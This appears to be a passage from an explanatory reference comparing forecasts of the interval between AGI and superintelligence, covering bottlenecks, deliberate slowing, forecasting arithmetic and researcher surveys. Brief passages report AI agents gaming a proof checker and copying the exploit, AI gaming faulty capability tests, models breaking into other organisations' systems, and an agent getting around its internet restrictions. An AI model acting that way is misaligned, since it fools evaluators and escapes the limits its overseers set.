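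Tadepalli chose his inputs to span the published evidence, so he warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. His more robust result is that slow gains in efficiency are a more likely obstacle than tasks only people can do. That result still depends on METR's time horizons, which he uses to infer how quickly AI takes over research. If choosing a research direction is hard for reasons other than how long it takes, people could remain necessary for longer than he expects.

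### Data beyond what people have written

Larger models need more data, and developers may run out of new high-quality text later this decade, according to a forecast that Genewein and colleagues cite. AI can write any amount of text, but training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, partly because rare ideas disappear. If one sentence in a hundred contains an unusual idea, a sample of 100 sentences has a 37 percent chance of missing it (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and a model trained only on a sample without the idea can't pass it on.

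The usual reply is that AI can improve its output before learning from it. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It searched ahead for better moves than its first guess, then trained on what it found, which improved its later guesses. Developers can do something similar in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder in fields such as business strategy.

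Cunningham and colleagues are unsure how much the need for data would slow progress. Better filtering of existing text may bring only a one-time boost, but AI could help create new training tasks. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, an automated researcher would need data more than clever ideas for algorithms, and could still be short of it.

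### Physical experiments and new concepts

Some research steps take time no matter how quickly the researcher thinks. If designing a new chip takes six months and manufacturing it takes another eighteen, an AI that designed it instantly would save only a quarter of the two years. Genewein and colleagues expect such delays to slow self-improvement, particularly where it depends on better hardware. Those who expect a software-only jump reply that better algorithms can run on existing chips. That reply is strong for progress in programming but weaker for biology or robotics, which many definitions of superintelligence include or depend on.

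Physical experiments would matter even more if AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, proposes that this limit, the "abstraction barrier", may exist. People arrived at concepts such as force by observing the world and testing their ideas against it, while a language model learns those concepts from text without going through that process.

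Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has run the experiment, so their view is an intuition. The example also compares one model with centuries of human work, so a fairer test would give the model instruments and let many copies work for a long time.

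Genewein and colleagues mention FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that found mathematical constructions and algorithms outside their training data. These discoveries weaken the case for the barrier but don't refute it, because a new construction can still consist of familiar concepts.

If the barrier is real, each AI might stay near human level while groups of AIs kept improving. Those groups could then meet the expert-group definition of superintelligence but not the AI Futures Project's. An AI that learned new concepts from its own experiments might get past the barrier, but only as fast as it could run the experiments.

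### Coordinating many agents

A large collective of agents would spend most of its effort on messages if every agent had to consult every other. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. Human organisations use layers of managers so that not everyone has to consult everyone else, but information then travels slowly and loses detail.

Genewein and colleagues point out that an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, so AI collectives might need fewer layers of management. They also warn that the effort needed for coordination could still grow quickly, and that nobody knows which problems large groups of AIs can solve better than small ones. Today's groups gain mostly from doing many things at once. Their specialisation, an important source of strength in human organisations, is often superficial.

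Fast communication between AI agents can also spread mistakes. In one simulated mathematics conference, an agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly copied the trick. Some protested, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

A faulty test like this one could also stall self-improvement. Each round of the research loop has to test whether the new AI is better than the old one. Once AI surpasses people, people can no longer supply the comparison, and an AI that searches hard for a high score may get it by exploiting errors in the test instead of becoming more capable. AI can help write new tests, but Genewein and colleagues regard a practical test of general superhuman intelligence as an unsolved problem.

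### Software alone or the whole economy

Ege Erdil and colleagues, who built a model of AI automation for the research group Epoch AI, argue that progress depends on automating the wider economy as well as research. AI raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for chips, power stations and data. These make AI more capable, which raises output further.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths of the software and economic loops add up to more than 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops add 0.4, progress from software alone would slow down, but the whole system would speed up because its total is 1.1. The step to superintelligence would then need new factories and power stations as well as new code, and could take much longer than one driven by software alone.

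Recent evidence gives Erdil's side some support. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the software loop would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by 15 percent. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent, based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over a period in which the index rose by 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, in which case the true gain would be even further below 15 percent. However, they expect the gain per point to be rising, so it may now be higher than the average for that period.

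The economic loop also looks weak for now. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies can already buy more chips as they grow, without waiting for the rest of the economy, but most of the money for those chips comes from investors who expect future revenue.

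Researchers who expect a software-only jump reply that the economy changes too slowly to matter. If better software made the same chips a thousand times as productive within a year, superintelligence could arrive before anyone could build a new power station. Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed in his model for this reason, and Cunningham and colleagues also expect the economic feedback loops to be slower than the software one.

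A software-only jump might still fall short of superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The software loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate while progress in medicine or management stayed slow. Superintelligence, if defined as superhuman ability at virtually all tasks, would then arrive much later than the speed of AI research suggests. But the broad abilities could catch up quickly if the research produced AI that learned efficiently in new fields.

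The jump could also be brief. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief jump a "growth spurt". A few months of very fast progress are therefore weak evidence that it will continue to superintelligence.

### Deliberate slowing

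People could also slow AI down on purpose. Genewein and colleagues think that an accident, misuse or a public backlash could lead governments to restrict AI research or cap its pace. Local opposition to data centres already affects the supply of compute. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

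AI companies also paused some of their own work in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

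On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for an extra year or two. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Agreement on the pace has been harder to reach. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it has no legal force. METR's November study still found Anthropic progressing about twice as fast as before. The study's main measure covered the year to October, so it could have missed a slowdown in the last few weeks of that period.

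A pause by one company may have little effect on the date of the first superintelligence. If the leading company stops for six months and its closest rival is three months behind, the rival takes the lead halfway through the pause, and the first superintelligence arrives only three months later than it would have. A longer delay requires the rivals to stop too. Genewein and colleagues think coordinated international rules would be hard to achieve and are perhaps unrealistic, because countries that hold back risk losing economic and military power to those that don't. They also note the objection that slower progress would delay benefits in medicine and climate science.

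An extra year or two would matter most if the interval between AGI and superintelligence is short. It would at least triple a six-month interval but add only 5 to 10 percent to a twenty-year one.

### Forecasts at full speed and forecasts of what will happen

Some forecasts describe how fast AI could progress if developers moved as fast as possible. These should already allow for scarce chips, slow experiments and other technical limits, but they leave out deliberate slowing. For example, the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if developers do not deliberately slow down.

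To turn such a forecast into a prediction, a forecaster must also estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much it would achieve. Suppose the chance of superintelligence within three years of AGI is 60 percent at full speed and 20 percent if governments intervene. If the chance of intervention is 40 percent, the overall figure is:

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about the technology and still publish 60 and 44 percent, because the first estimates what is feasible and the second what will happen. If governments do intervene and superintelligence takes ten years, that does not prove the first forecaster wrong, because the 60 percent applied only if governments did not intervene.

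Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for policymakers, with separate forecasts for different policies, so that a government can see how its actions might change the outcome. A single probability gives little information about this. They also distinguish the date when AI gains an ability from the dates when people deploy it and when it transforms society. For example, a company could have a superintelligence in its laboratory long before regulators let anyone else use it.

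The speed of progress probably affects the chance of a slowdown. Very fast progress leaves less time to agree on rules, but it may also cause accidents that persuade governments to act. If the second effect is stronger, a forecast that assumes no slowdown is least reliable when it gives the earliest dates.

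## The published dates compared on common terms

A fair comparison needs a date, a definition and some idea of how likely the date is, but few forecasters have published all three. The table lists eleven forecasts from people and organisations that expect AGI soon, with phrases such as "in five years" converted to calendar dates. A dash means the statement contained no figure.

| Who and when | AGI or nearest milestone | Superintelligence or nearest milestone | Interval |
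|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | – |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder: mid-2032 | ASI, far ahead of the best humans | 60% chance of under 3 years |
| Scott Alexander, by June 2026 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 2034 | (a) Smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields; (b) able to advance technology by a century in a year | (a) 4 years; (b) 10 years |
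| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI": early 2027 | – | – |
| Turner, October 2026 | – | No definition: possibly October 2027 to April 2028 | – |
| Patel, November 2026 | – | No definition: by 2030 | – |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | – | AI that learns as well as a person and so becomes superhuman: 2030 to 2045 | – |
| Altman, September 2024 | – | No definition: possibly 2030 to 2035 | – |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AI with all the complex abilities people have: 2030 to 2035 | "No one really knows" | – |
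| Goertzel, early 2024 | Human-level AI: 2027 to 2032 | "Radically superhuman" AI | A few years |
| Legg, since 2001 | Human-level AI: 50% chance by 2028 | – | – |

Only Alexander and Goertzel give an interval that starts at AGI. Lifland's starts at an automated coder, which is not the same as AGI.

Alexander gives the fullest answer in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He puts the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He then estimates how long two kinds of superintelligence would take to follow. The first is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields, though not necessarily the same AI in each field. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving within a year of AGI and a 75 percent chance within ten years. The second is AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year if it controlled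 its own laboratories and factories. He gives that a 25 percent chance of arriving within two years of AGI and a 75 percent chance within fifty.

His median interval is therefore four years by one definition and ten by the other. Both figures are based on the same beliefs about AI, so the six-year difference comes entirely from the definitions.

The other rows come from shorter statements. Sutskever gave his range of 5 to 20 years in his interview with Patel. Altman wrote in the essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which the table shows as 2,000 to 4,000 days. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave his forecast to reporters in London, and Goertzel gave his at a conference in Panama. Legg's forecast appears in a footnote by the AI Futures Project. Patel's comes from Mowshowitz, who reports in a heading that Patel "now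 expects superintelligence by 2030".

### Possible dates and likely dates

Some of these dates are much weaker claims than others. Turner thinks superintelligence *could* be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV, and Altman also described his date as a possibility. Someone could honestly make Turner's statement whether they put the chance of superintelligence in 2027 at 10 percent or 90 percent.

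News headlines often use the same kind of wording. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" describes the early end of a range. A reader who takes it for the most likely date will overestimate the experts' confidence and think they disagree with anyone whose central estimate is 2035, even someone who accepts that 2027 is possible.

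Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks about METR's findings in November. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress and sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. This is again only a possibility, and it concerns a takeover rather than superintelligence, either of which could happen without the other. The table therefore omits the forecast, although it was among the most alarming made that month.

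Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50 percent, "but not so far under". Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Why subtracting medians misleads

A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks an event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. When someone publishes a median for AGI and another for superintelligence, subtracting one from the other can give a badly wrong estimate of the interval between the two events.

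Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely.

| | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Second future | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years |
| Third future | 2040 | 2042 | 2 years |
| Median of the column | 2030 | 2042 | 2 years |

The median dates are 12 years apart, but the median interval from AGI to superintelligence is two years. In two of the three futures, superintelligence follows within two years of AGI, so this forecaster expects a short interval. Subtracting the median dates is misleading because the AGI date comes from the second future and the superintelligence date from the third, and no future in the table has a 12-year interval.

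Averages don't have this problem. If each year counts from its start, the average AGI date is two-thirds of the way through 2032. The average superintelligence date is six years later, which matches the average interval. But forecasters rarely publish averages, because a small chance of a very late date can dominate them. In December 2025, for example, Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. An average also has no meaning if the event might never happen.

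Adding medians causes the same problem. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and his median wait for the century-in-a-year kind of superintelligence is ten years. These add up to 2044, but he never stated that date as his forecast. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and that kind of superintelligence in the late 2030s. These dates are earlier because the scenario describes one future in which AI doesn't hit a serious obstacle, while the medians account for many futures in which it does.

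The only reliable way to learn what someone believes about the interval is to ask them directly, as Alexander asked himself. He didn't say whether the interval would be shorter if AGI came early, which a full forecast would include. The AI Futures Project's December model does link the length of the interval to when AGI arrives.

### Who has changed their forecasts since 2025

The table also mixes statements from different years, and the forecasts have changed a lot in that time. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then most of the way back.

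In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, superintelligence arrives in late 2027. By the end of 2025, a new model from the group behind it gave 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that his own forecast was now around 2030. He added that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. The scenario was one plausible story, and part of the apparent delay comes from people having read 2027 as the group's forecast.

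Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said that many other people also moved their forecasts later in 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He thought AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen, and that the inertia of the real world would delay any complete change in society. The argument about inertia concerns AI's effects more than its abilities, so it is a weaker reason to expect superintelligence itself later.

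In 2026 the forecasts started moving earlier instead of later. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the group reported slightly earlier forecasts again, though it put more emphasis on having better evidence than on the change of date.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After the estimate, all the members who made forecasts thought 2027 likely. Lifland and colleagues admit that METR's result was unlikely under their model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of it had given less than a 4 percent chance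 that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's 1.7 times | February 2027 |
| Continue the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
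| Continue the growth in how much AI helps employees, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |

The results fall within about a year and a half of each other, which is close for forecasts of this kind. But all four methods use data about progress at AI companies, much of it from Anthropic, so a flaw in those data could move all the dates together. The February result also became later when the group added the requirement that the simulations match a slower pace in May 2026.

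These are all dates for an AI that can take over AI research. The group also tried a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, which puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. Davidson doubts that METR's study settles whether that condition holds. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is better at it than he had thought and is improving faster, but only moderately more confident that this would lead to an explosion ending in superintelligence.

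Recent models have added much more research labour than Davidson expected, which strengthens the first step of the feedback loop. The pace of progress has already doubled without a shortage of compute for experiments, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims that compute will hold research back. But a shortage could still start to matter later, which he always found more plausible. So his AGI date should change more than the interval he expects between AGI and superintelligence. Moving both dates forward by the same amount assumes that the interval stays the same, which Davidson rejects.

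Patel's forecast appears to have moved further than most. In December 2025 he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" and expected that AI companies would still not have automated all knowledge work in 2030. If Mowshowitz's heading is accurate, he now expects superintelligence by that year.

Karthik Tadepalli, who modelled automated research earlier in 2026, moved the other way. He first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed its findings. By 22 November, he had become less and less comfortable with that position, as he explains in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He thinks growth in compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments are a different use of the same chips.

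Mowshowitz barely changed his forecast, because he had already revised it heavily based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. Legg has kept his date of 2028 since 2001. According to the AI Futures Project, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would run on supercomputers by 2010, but in 1999 he changed this to 2040, with machines far surpassing people by 2050. His 1999 forecast is one of the earliest to give dates for both AGI and superintelligence, which it places ten years apart.

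Many of November's revisions respond to the same METR study of Anthropic. Their agreement shows that informed people find the study persuasive, but it adds little independent evidence that the study is right. If METR is wrong, several forecasters will be wrong together. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that outsiders cannot check the study's central judgement because of Anthropic's redactions.

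### Four forecasts under one definition

Comparing when each forecaster expects the same capability can show how much of the spread in dates comes from differing definitions. A convenient capability to compare is AI that can match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project gives a date for this level, which falls short of its own definition of ASI, and several other people describe something similar under other names.

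The last column is this reference's own estimate. None of the forecasters has endorsed it.

| Forecaster | Term and published date | Estimated date for top-expert AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI", early 2027 | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI, 35 to 65% before 2028 | About the start of 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, just under 50% in 2027 | 2028 or early 2029 |
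| Alexander, by June 2026 | A century of technology in a year, late 2030s | 2035 to 2038 |

Anthropic's entry needs the least conversion. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. That's close to the common standard, but "most" fields is fewer than "virtually all", so the estimate adds some months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true. The estimate for Mowshowitz starts with a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and adds a short delay, because he expects such an AI to build a more general one quickly.

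Alexander's median wait for AI that surpasses the top geniuses is four years. Adding that to 2031, from his most likely scenario, and to 2034, his median for AGI, gives a range of 2035 to 2038. Adding medians is unreliable, as his own figures show, so using both starting points gives a rough idea of the error. His standard is also slightly different, since the AI must do more than match top experts, but in fewer fields.

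The gap between Anthropic's forecast and the AI Futures Project's shrinks the most on common terms. Anthropic predicted what Redwood Research calls "AGI" in early 2027, and the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of what Tadepalli calls "superintelligence" by the end of that year. The two forecasts describe nearly the same system less than a year apart, though the two words alone might suggest that the AI Futures Project expected far more dramatic progress.

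Using a common definition also narrows the gap between the AI Futures Project and Alexander, but only by about a third. His most likely date for the stronger superintelligence, about 2038, is ten years after the project's date for top-expert AI. Under the common definition, the gap is seven years. If one starts from his median date for AGI instead, the gap falls from 16 years to 10.

Some of the rest comes from the age of Alexander's forecast. He wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project on dates and preferred Lifland's later numbers to Kokotajlo's. Lifland has since moved his forecast much earlier. In December 2025 he did not expect even an automated coder until mid-2032, but by November 2026 he thought an AI that could also replace the researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If Alexander still defers to him, several of those seven to ten years may already be gone.

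The disagreement between Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project is just as large on common terms, because they wrote in the same month about the same milestone and had the same report available. Tadepalli argues that METR studied only the automation of AI research, and that people who expect superintelligence late usually dispute the next step, from an AI that excels at research to one that excels at everything. Those people think this step will require data from other fields that no AI company can collect quickly. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't studied it closely enough to take a side. He doubts superintelligence will arrive in 2027 but gives no other date.

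Sutskever's range also changes little under the common standard, because a system that learned every job as well as the best people would meet it. Even the early end of his range, 2030, is about two years after the AI Futures Project's date, and the late end is 17 years after it. His estimate is a year old, but he based it on a belief that current AI lacks a basic principle of learning, and faster progress on benchmarks would not necessarily change that belief.

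### What surveys of researchers found

All these forecasters have strong views about AI and chose to publish them, so they may not represent the field. In a few surveys, researchers have asked larger groups about the time between AGI and superintelligence.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first well-known survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and received 170 replies, from participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and some of the most cited researchers in the field. They asked how likely it was that, once AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, it would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty.

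| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents (median) | 10% | 75% |
| Most cited researchers (median) | 5% | 50% |

One of the conferences was about AGI, and its attendees probably take superintelligence more seriously than most researchers do. This may explain why the most cited researchers expected a longer interval, though only 29 of them replied.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, later put a similar question to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The wording was more demanding at both ends of the interval, which began when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and ended when they were vastly better than people at all professions. In 2016, when the survey had 352 respondents, the median answer was again a 10 percent chance within two years. In 2022, when it had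 738, the median was a 60 percent chance within thirty years.

These researchers expected a much slower transition to superintelligence than the AI Futures Project does. Lifland gives a 30 percent chance that ASI will arrive within a year of automated coding, a milestone easier to reach than the starting point AI Impacts used. His definition of ASI may be easier to meet than "vastly better", but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

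Neither group is a clearly better guide. The AI Futures Project argues that most experts have not thought deeply about such forecasts, and cites the 2023 AI Impacts survey as evidence. Researchers' forecasts differed greatly depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. People with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both questions. But settled beliefs can also be wrong, as the project's own revisions show. The surveys also took place before anyone had measured AI speeding up research at a major company.

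Forecasting sites give earlier dates for AGI than the surveys do. In December 2025 a combination of questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two such sites, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent, according to the AI Futures Project. That figure does not indicate how long superintelligence would take to follow AGI.

The 2023 survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. That standard is at least as demanding as top-expert AI, for which the AI Futures Project's date is about 19 years earlier. The survey's slightly stricter wording can explain only part of the gap. Its age probably explains more, since the median answer to the same question had moved from 2060 to 2047 in just one year.
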